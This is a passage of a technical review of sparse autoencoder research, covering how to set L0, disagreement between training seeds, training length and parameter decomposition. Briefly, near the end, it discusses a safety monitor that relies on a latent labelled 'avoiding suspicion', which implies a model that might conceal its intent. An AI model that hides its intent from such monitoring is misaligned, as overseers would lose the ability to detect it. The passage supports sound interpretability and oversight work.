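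Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested setting L0 too high and too low, using 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. Setting L0 somewhat too high therefore did less damage than setting it too low.

Even the correct L0 does not prevent absorption, since absorption saves active latents.

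### Why reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary

Using the same 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with a correct SAE, which they built from the true features and limited to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct SAE. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, though their latents hardly resembled the true features.

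The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct SAE, because its encoder was not retrained for the lower L0. But the ten-input example shows the same reversal and doesn't have this problem. A training method that always found the true features would rank below existing methods on the usual plot of reconstruction against L0 wherever L0 was too low.

### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs in the decoder that latents are mixing features. Most inputs do not contain any given feature, so the direction of a latent that represents only one feature should be nearly perpendicular to most inputs. A latent that mixes several features overlaps with every input that contains any of them.

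Their measure takes a batch of b activation vectors and computes

z = (x − a) · d

for every activation vector x and every decoder direction d, where a is the decoder's constant vector. With h latents, this gives b × h numbers. Sorted from largest to smallest, they give the score

sₙ = the number at position n × b

A lower score suggests cleaner latents. The value of n has to be well above any plausible L0, because the largest values come from latents that should be active. In language models, setting n to about half the number of latents worked best.

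For example, with two inputs, four latents and n = 2, s₂ is the fourth largest of eight dot products. If the dot products are (1, 0, 0, 0) for one input and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the other, s₂ is 0. If mixing changes them to (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1, 0, 0.3), s₂ rises to 0.3.

To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs that differ only in L0 and looks for the L0 with the lowest score. In the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, and nearly flat just above that value.

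An alternative measure needs no activations:

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. This measure was still lowest near the true L0 when 50 features shared 40 dimensions. However, it could mislead if a network represents related concepts in similar directions, because a dictionary whose directions are further apart than the real ones might then score lowest.

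Training SAEs at many L0 values takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run. They started with a high L0 and reduced it slowly, because letting it fall too low can permanently damage the dictionary. This worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Evidence from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, each on 500 million tokens. They compared sₙ with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a concept from a few latents. In both networks, sₙ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that point. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best L0 was about 200 to 250.

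They then looked up the L0 of public SAEs listed in both SAE Lens and Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. Most were below 100, and they concluded that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

The agreement with probing is good evidence for the measure, since the probing tasks use labels that aren't used to calculate sₙ. But interpreting the measure takes more judgement than on toy data. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the lowest score falls in a long, shallow stretch, so the researchers instead used the "elbow" just before the steep rise. The score also doesn't always rise when L0 is too high, especially for JumpReLU SAEs, so it is much better at detecting an L0 that is too low.

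The conclusion about public SAEs is plausible for those similar to the SAEs tested, but it is an extrapolation for the rest. The estimate of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of a small network with one dictionary size, and the best L0 should be lower for smaller dictionaries.

### Training at a high L0 and using a low one

Google DeepMind had earlier reported a related result from testing dictionaries without their encoders. Its researchers kept each SAE's decoder directions and used a search algorithm to choose the latents for each input. Dictionaries trained at a high L0 were better than those trained at a low L0, even when the search could use only a few latents. In one comparison using 20 active latents, a dictionary trained with about 100 preserved the language model's predictions better than one trained for 20.

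This supports training at a higher L0 and discarding the weaker activations afterwards. But it doesn't fully agree with the toy experiments, in which training at a low L0 gave better reconstruction at that L0, possibly because the DeepMind SAEs used an L1 penalty, and a strong penalty may harm the directions in other ways. The team presented the result as preliminary, and its scores measured how well the SAEs preserved the network's predictions, not whether the latents matched real features.

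### What went wrong in Plascencia's 200 SAEs

In Plascencia's synthetic tests, none of 200 SAEs recovered the 256 true features, despite near-perfect reconstruction. L0 was also badly wrong in these tests. Plascencia designed the data to study nesting, in which one feature of a pair occurs only when the other does. But the share of nested pairs made little difference to the results, and no latent met the criterion for merging two features.

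The sparsity penalty made more difference. The table shows the results with 256 latents, half the pairs nested, and about six features in an average input.

| L1 penalty (λ) | Active latents per input | Median similarity of a feature to its closest latent | Features with a latent at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.0003 | 75 | 0.51 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 78 | 0.57 | 15 |
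| 0.003 | 115 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 0.58 | 0 |

We would expect this combination of near-perfect reconstruction and wrong directions if L0 is far too high. But even making the penalty 100 times stronger never brought L0 near six, and the best directions came with one of the higher L0 values. The count includes activations as small as 10⁻⁸, so many of the active latents may have had almost no effect. The wrong L0 was therefore part of the failure, but none of the tested penalties corrected it.

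Stopping too early is an unlikely explanation. Doubling the training barely helped, and a more conventional optimiser reached a median similarity of 0.74 within about 60,000 steps, then made no progress over the next 140,000. The SAEs may still have been stuck in a poor solution. One could test this directly by fixing the decoder to the true features, training the best encoder for it, and comparing the loss with that of the original SAEs. A lower loss with the true dictionary would mean the original training got stuck, while a higher loss would mean the objective itself favours a wrong dictionary for this type of SAE.

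A rough calculation suggests that the encoder is a large part of the problem. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125 in magnitude, so six features with strengths between 1 and 2 would add noise of about 0.47 to the reading for any absent feature. With 250 absent features, about four would have readings above 1, as high as those of some features that are present. An encoder that used the true directions would therefore make many mistakes. A trained encoder could do somewhat better, but it still has only one linear step and a ReLU to separate the features.

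The most likely explanation is that a plain L1 SAE is too limited for such crowded data, and that this limitation causes the high L0. Doubling the number of latents helped more than any other change, but even then only 3.6% of features had a closely matching latent of their own. Training TopK SAEs with k = 6 on the same data would show whether a correct L0 is enough. This should be quick, since 20 runs with the conventional optimiser took less than ten minutes.

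### More active latents can be less reliable

Other evidence seems to favour a lower L0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents active on a text stay active when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 59.1% at k = 64 and 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size changed this chance by less than two percentage points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so measuring it would not have revealed the drop.

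This happens because raising k brings the scores near the cut-off closer together. At k = 32, the last latent selected and the first one rejected had nearly equal scores in about 10% of examples, compared with 54% at k = 128. When the scores are that close, a small change in wording can swap the two latents. Among the active latents closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

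Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the text is reworded. This raised the figure for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The term did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

These results do not show that 32 is closer than 128 to GPT-2's correct L0. A higher k adds borderline activations, which are the first to disappear when the wording changes. *SynthSAEBench* found a similar trade-off with known features. At a higher L0, latents detected their features more often but also gave more false alarms.

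A high score in this test can also reflect too little training. In the smallest SAE, with k = 32, the chance of staying active fell from 80% after 200,000 training tokens to 65% after 10 million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used at least 50 times as many tokens on language models. The SAEs in this test were also trained mainly on single tokens but tested on averages over whole texts, which may have produced more borderline activations.

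### Is there one right L0?

The forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the strongest version of the claim, that the true L0 of the data is the only valid setting. This holds in the toy experiments with as many latents as features but needs qualifying for language models.

Inputs differ in complexity, so an L0 that is right on average can be wrong for most of them. In the ten-input example, the true L0 was 1.2, but each input contained zero, one or two features, so no fixed k would suit them all. BatchTopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem. The right average still depends on the text, though, so an SAE trained on novels might need a different L0 from one trained on computer code.

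On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 left most of the dot products z closer to zero than an L0 of 200 did, but it also produced a separate group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were active too often and others not often enough, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU sets a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. On toy data, its L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

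The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features, though the latents still showed hedging. The data in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, but an L0 of 25 suited most SAEs with 4,096 latents. None recovered the features perfectly at any L0 tested.

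For a language model, the best L0 is a compromise that depends on the layer, the text and the dictionary size, so a value found for one SAE is only a starting point for another. Researchers can use sₙ to rule out values that are too low, but they need another test, such as sparse probing, to check whether L0 is too high.

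## Retraining with a different random seed

A researcher who doubts a latent can retrain the SAE from a different seed and check whether the latent reappears. Paulo and Belrose (2026) applied this test to whole dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only about 30% of them.

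When Paulo and Belrose first released the result in January 2025, many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature of a model. If each run produces a largely different list, no single run's list can be complete.

### Counting shared latents

Paulo and Belrose matched latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

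A cosine similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46°, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, but it is far above chance. Llama 3 8B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and the best match among 131,000 random directions in that space would typically be below 0.1.

On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. The pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, with an average similarity of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Letting several latents match the same partner hardly changed the shared percentage, so near-duplicate latents, which can inflate MMCS, made little difference here.

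Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs were added.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the predictions based on its description were correct 86.5% of the time. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a clear description is poor evidence that a particular latent will appear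 again with a different seed.

Anyone repeating the test on public SAEs should first check which seeds the SAEs were trained with. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between the collection's SAEs for different layers may therefore be partly due to their shared starting weights.

### What changes the overlap

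In Paulo and Belrose's tests, larger dictionaries and higher k reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early and last layers. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs. These results fit earlier studies of GPT-2 that found over 90% of latents shared, since those studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

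Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Absorption becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active latents, but both changes increased agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. TopK may make this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another from the top k.

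Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several designs on the same layer.

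| Design | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

SAE designs that reconstruct better tend to be less stable, although JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents reduces the number of equally good solutions an SAE can learn.

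Agreement between seeds is a risky way to choose k. Agreement was highest at the lowest k tested, but when L0 is too low, runs can agree on the same mixed directions. The most reproducible SAE might therefore have a badly wrong L0.

### Is high agreement achievable?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency between runs, and that it should be a standard test of any SAE. One of their reasons is practical. Interpreting a dictionary takes a lot of work, which others can reuse only if the same latents appear in other runs. They accept a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured consistency.

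Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n latents with decoder directions aᵢ and a′ⱼ,

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one matching. It is 1 if the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and sign of their latents. Ignoring the sign is slightly too generous, because latent activations cannot be negative and a latent pointing the opposite way does a different job.

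TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M after 500 million tokens. This result is favourable because Song and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs.

The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that matched. If three-quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35, the average would also be 0.80. In fact, about 83% of pairs were above 0.58, compared with 75% in that example. Song and colleagues' SAEs therefore seem to have agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's did on the same model, and the difference in measures explains only part of the gap. Their dictionaries were half the size and came from a different part of the network, and their comparison did not require the encoders to match.

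They also reach the opposite conclusion about designs, finding TopK among the most consistent and plain L1 less consistent. One likely reason is that their L1 SAEs had many latents that were almost never active, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. Duplicate latents could also matter, because Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same partner. It is too early to recommend TopK for its consistency, especially since Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs when it came from TopK.

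Their theoretical argument starts from a result about sparse descriptions. Suppose two dictionaries can each rebuild every activation vector perfectly using at most k latents, and neither allows two different descriptions of the same vector. With enough varied data, the dictionaries must then be the same apart from order and scale. To guarantee this, the theorem requires k × C(n, k)² suitable examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With k = 3, that is 940,800 examples for 16 latents and more than 10²⁴ for 16,384. Fewer may well be enough in practice. The larger problems are that real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly and that the theorem does not show that training finds the best solution.

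In a test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and L1 SAEs scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the L1 SAEs had recovered almost nothing.

When the SAEs had twice as many latents as there were features, they scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and each run ended up with a different selection. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore differ even when each has found nearly all the features.

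Common features were the most reproducible. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity across seeds was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency with exceptions, including a large group of frequently active latents that had no counterpart in the other run.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover the most common ones first. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their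 directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

This is good evidence that much of a dictionary does not depend on the random seed. It is weaker evidence that its features are atoms, because any mixture of features that training reliably produces would also persist across seeds. The theory is also least reassuring about rare features, which are often the ones a safety assessor is looking for.

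### Two runs, one plane

An unmatched latent may also come from a region of activation space that both runs captured but divided differently. Suppose a network represents a compass heading as a point that can lie anywhere in a plane. One SAE might learn three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can rebuild any point in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active. But every direction in one set is 60° from the nearest directions in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all six latents as unmatched.

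Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data. They created 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. Latents for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run and measured how well these accounted for the unstable latents of another. The fit was nearly as good as within a single run, even though individual latents rarely reappeared.

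However, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a fixed subspace of that size. So the finding supports the idea that runs divide a common region differently, but it gives little information about where any one latent should point. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism that can produce unstable latents and don't claim that it produces all of them.

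They also tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching them off. Removing a given number of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones) and were more likely to respond to the spelling of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

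This is reassuring for most uses, since an analysis of what usually drives the network's predictions will rely mainly on stable latents. It is less reassuring for safety work, where the important latent may be rare.

Pooling several runs may be a practical remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the usual size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE and scored slightly better on automated interpretability, but slightly worse on two other benchmarks. Some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

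### Removing the encoder

Part of the disagreement may come from the encoder, which has to select the active latents in a single step. Its errors then affect how training adjusts the dictionary. The same weakness probably contributed to the failure of Plascencia's 200 SAEs.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with sparse coding, an older technique that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. In the notation used earlier, their method, ConSDL, looks for the non-negative activations c that minimise

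½‖x − Dc − a‖² + λ‖c‖₁

It does this by adjusting c repeatedly while the dictionary D stays fixed. It then recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage, and uses them to update the dictionary. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

In synthetic data with 768 dimensions and up to 12,288 features, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested. TopK SAEs did nearly as well with 3,072 equally common features, at an average similarity of 0.98, but scored only 0.18 with 12,288. Running ConSDL's optimisation on a finished TopK dictionary improved its activations in the first case but not in the second, because the dictionary was already wrong. The better method therefore has to be used during training.

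Choi and colleagues then compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two language models and two vision models, using three seeds each. ConSDL's matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average of the other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The improvement was clearer in the correlation between the activations of matched latents, where ConSDL reached 0.78, 13.3% above the best alternative.

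These results are good evidence that the encoder contributes to seed dependence, but they don't show that the more consistent latents are more correct on real networks. Agreement between seeds closely tracked recovery of the true features in the synthetic tests, but those features occurred independently of each other, so absorption could not produce false agreement.

Leaving out the penalty on similar latents can also inflate agreement. On Pythia-160M, doing so raised decoder agreement from 0.81 to 0.84 but left 3,191 duplicates among 12,288 latents. ConSDL takes more computation than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

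### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Some researchers now try to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. For example, if a layer doubles its first input and triples its second, its weight matrix is the sum of one matrix that does the doubling and another that does the tripling. When the second input is zero, deleting the tripling matrix doesn't change the layer's output. Other pairs of matrices have the same sum but mix the two inputs, so both matrices are needed even when one input is zero.

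Parameter decomposition searches for the first kind of split. It requires the parts to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed as rarely as possible.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), worked on toy networks but only within a narrow range of settings. The researcher had to choose in advance how many parts could be active on each input, which nobody would know for a real network. Each part was as large as the whole network, so memory use grew quickly. APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, and such estimates are often inaccurate.

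A bad setting led APD's developers to at least one conclusion they later rejected. They had applied APD to a toy network in which 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and concluded that the network's output weights contained a separate mechanism for each function. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) found that the output weights acted as a single block, and attributes the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of active parts.

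Their stochastic version removes that setting. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A small trained function gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, and the method multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount. Training rewards low values of g but also requires the network's output to stay the same, so g should be low only for parts the network can do without.

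On toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the right directions almost exactly, and in the basic superposition test it did so from different seeds. It still needed some tuning. If the pressure towards low importance was too weak, several parts served one function, and if it was too strong, the importance values shrank and the output got worse.

The block of output weights also shows how results can come to depend on the seed. The network uses the whole block on almost every input, so no way of splitting it makes any part less necessary. The method split the block into 50 parts whose sum was meaningful but whose individual directions were arbitrary, like the two sets of axes in the plane.

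*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random weakening may miss the few combinations of deletions that would do the most damage, so the new version searches for them during training. The table gives the agreement between seeds as MMCS, along with results for transcoders, sparse tools trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

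| What is compared | MMCS between seeds | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions the parts write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions the parts read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.44 | – |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 | – |

The agreement is well above chance but low. The figure for whole parts is lower mainly because the measure is stricter. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions, so two parts that match at 0.8 in each direction score only 0.64.

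The training objective seems to matter a great deal, since transcoders fell from 0.81 to 0.44 when trained on the model's final output. That objective ignores any difference between activations that doesn't affect the output, which probably leaves more freedom in choosing directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They suggest that a network may have no single correct set of mechanisms and that many decompositions could be faithful to what it computes. They value agreement between seeds but consider faithfulness more important.

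This position is reasonable if each run's decomposition survives the deletion tests. But low agreement is also expected when training has not settled or has stopped in a poor solution, and these scores are not enough to distinguish between the explanations. If many decompositions are faithful, a claim that the model has a particular mechanism also needs to name the decomposition it relies on or hold across several.

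### What a failed match says about one latent

Suppose an assessor relies on a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion", retrains the SAE once, and finds no counterpart. The assessor can say that the training recipe does not reliably produce this latent. The network may still represent the property, since the second SAE could have split it among several latents or missed it.

A single retraining is also a small sample. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, so about a quarter of comparisons failed. Latents that almost never reappear made up about 10% of the dictionary and accounted for just under 40% of the failures. Most failures therefore came from latents that reappear in a fair number of runs. If a latent fails to reappear in three retrainings, its true reappearance rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence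 level. After eight failures, it could be as high as 31%.

The assessor can learn more by finding which latents in the new SAE are active on the same transcripts and checking whether together they reproduce the old latent's contribution. If they do, the information is in the network, but the label describes how one run divided it up. A monitor should use the whole group of latents, or a probe trained directly on examples. If the new latents don't reproduce the contribution, the old latent may be an artefact or a rare feature that the second run missed, and only further tests on the network itself can tell which.

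A successful match gives more support, though Nanda's near-dead cluster shows that two runs can also share an artefact.

Claims that a dictionary has no latent for some property need the most caution. If a latent appears in a quarter of runs, a single dictionary will lack it 75% of the time, and five dictionaries will all lack it 24% of the time.

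## Training length: reconstruction settles before the features do

Two runs can also disagree because both stopped too early. Huben probably stopped training the Othello SAEs too soon. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised agreement between seeds. Researchers usually decide when to stop by watching the reconstruction loss or a few benchmark scores, but several recent studies found that these level off while the latents' directions are still changing substantially.

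### A hundredfold difference in data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B). For each combination, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

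Reconstruction came close to its 500-million-token level early in training. For one BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after both 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 after 500 million. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.815 to 0.835, then fell to 0.821. Absorption got worse with more data in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, where the average score was about 0.1 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million.

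The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues compared each smaller-budget dictionary with its reference using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. This criterion requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree on a latent's partner and both similarities to exceed 0.7. A loose criterion requires only that the matchings agree.

| SAE | Criterion | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
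|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | Loose | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | Strict | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, Gemma 2 2B | Loose | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| ReLU, Gemma 2 2B | Strict | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK, Qwen3-8B | Strict | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| BatchTopK, Pythia-160M | Strict | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Many latents that fail the strict test are partway to their reference direction. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 73% of the BatchTopK latents would pass at a threshold of 0.3 and 49% at 0.5.

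The loose criterion is too weak to show that two latents mean the same thing. In one ReLU example on Gemma, both matchings paired latent 411 of the 5-million-token SAE with latent 2629 of the reference. Their average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Latent 411's automated description was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while latent 2629's was about mathematical expressions, code and formatting. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives, often followed by "than". Ghosh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

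### Did the runs share a start, and did they take the same number of steps?

Two details of the experiment affect what these percentages mean, and the paper leaves both unclear.

The paper doesn't report whether the runs began with the same random weights, but they almost certainly did. Two of its three example pairs join latents with the same number (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). In independent runs with 16,384 latents each, the chance of this happening in two pairs out of three is about 1 in 90 million. The two latents numbered 2782 had a similarity below 0.2, so they may have been matched mostly because each kept a trace of their shared starting direction.

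If so, the loose figures are probably inflated, and the strict ones may be too. The rise from 2.2% to 28.9% is still evidence of convergence, because longer runs have more opportunity to move away from their shared starting point. Sharing a starting point is a good way to test whether a longer run would have produced the same dictionary, but not to predict what another seed would produce. For that prediction, 28.9% is best read as optimistic.

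The paper reports holding the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but it also reports using batches of 2,048 and using each activation vector only once. These statements conflict, because 5 million vectors would then last only 2,441 steps, compared with about 244,000 for the reference.

If the smaller runs took fewer steps, they had less data and less training, and either could explain the poor matching. Training on the same 5 million vectors 100 times might then close some of the gap. If the number of steps was the same, the runs must have reused vectors or used smaller batches, and the result would mean SAEs need more varied data.

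The sparsity figures suggest that the 5-million-token ReLU SAE trained for more than 2,441 steps or had a shorter warm-up than the paper lists. The paper lists a 5,000-step warm-up for the sparsity penalty, so a run of 2,441 steps would have ended with the penalty at about half strength. However, the penalty seems to have reached full strength. With a penalty of 0.06, the SAE had 83 active latents per input and its reference had 84, while SAEs with half that penalty had about 270.

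### Starting from different seeds

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided both problems. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds and compared them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if both other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if neither did.

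With k = 64, 15% of the latents in these two groups were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. Of all latents, including those with a match in only one other run, 64% were stable at the end. Stability rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so anyone who looked only at the beginning could have mistaken the slow start for a plateau.

These matches appear genuine. When Lim and colleagues compared activations on the same text, stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match in another run, and at most 0.03 with their second-best match. But all the runs used the same data order, which probably made the dictionaries easier to match.

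When k was 256, stability stayed near zero throughout training. At the end, 69% of latents were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The SAE used 256 latents on every input, half the 512 dimensions of the activation vectors, so its L0 may simply have been far too high.

Even with a reasonable k, some disagreement seems permanent. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappear fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, compared with 9.8% in their main experiment at 1 billion tokens. The share that nearly always reappear was still rising slowly.

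### Fifty times longer on a small network

The gap between loss and agreement can be much wider when the dataset is small enough to go through many times. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activation vectors of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112.

Reconstruction loss was flat by epoch 20, but dictionaries trained from different seeds were still no more similar than random ones. Their mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Stopping when the loss flattened would have used at most 2% of the training it took for the similarity to level off.

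Short training had also made dictionaries on Pythia-410M seem unstable once they were too large relative to the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of dimensions the activations really use. With enough training, this threshold disappeared, and dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank all reached an MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a companion benchmark study, found the same problem in SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction already looked converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in what the latents responded to and what they did lagged behind. Similar decoder directions therefore don't show that two runs have learned latents that behave the same way.

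### How similar are random dictionaries?

These comparisons depend on knowing the random null, the MMCS that two random dictionaries of the same size would have.

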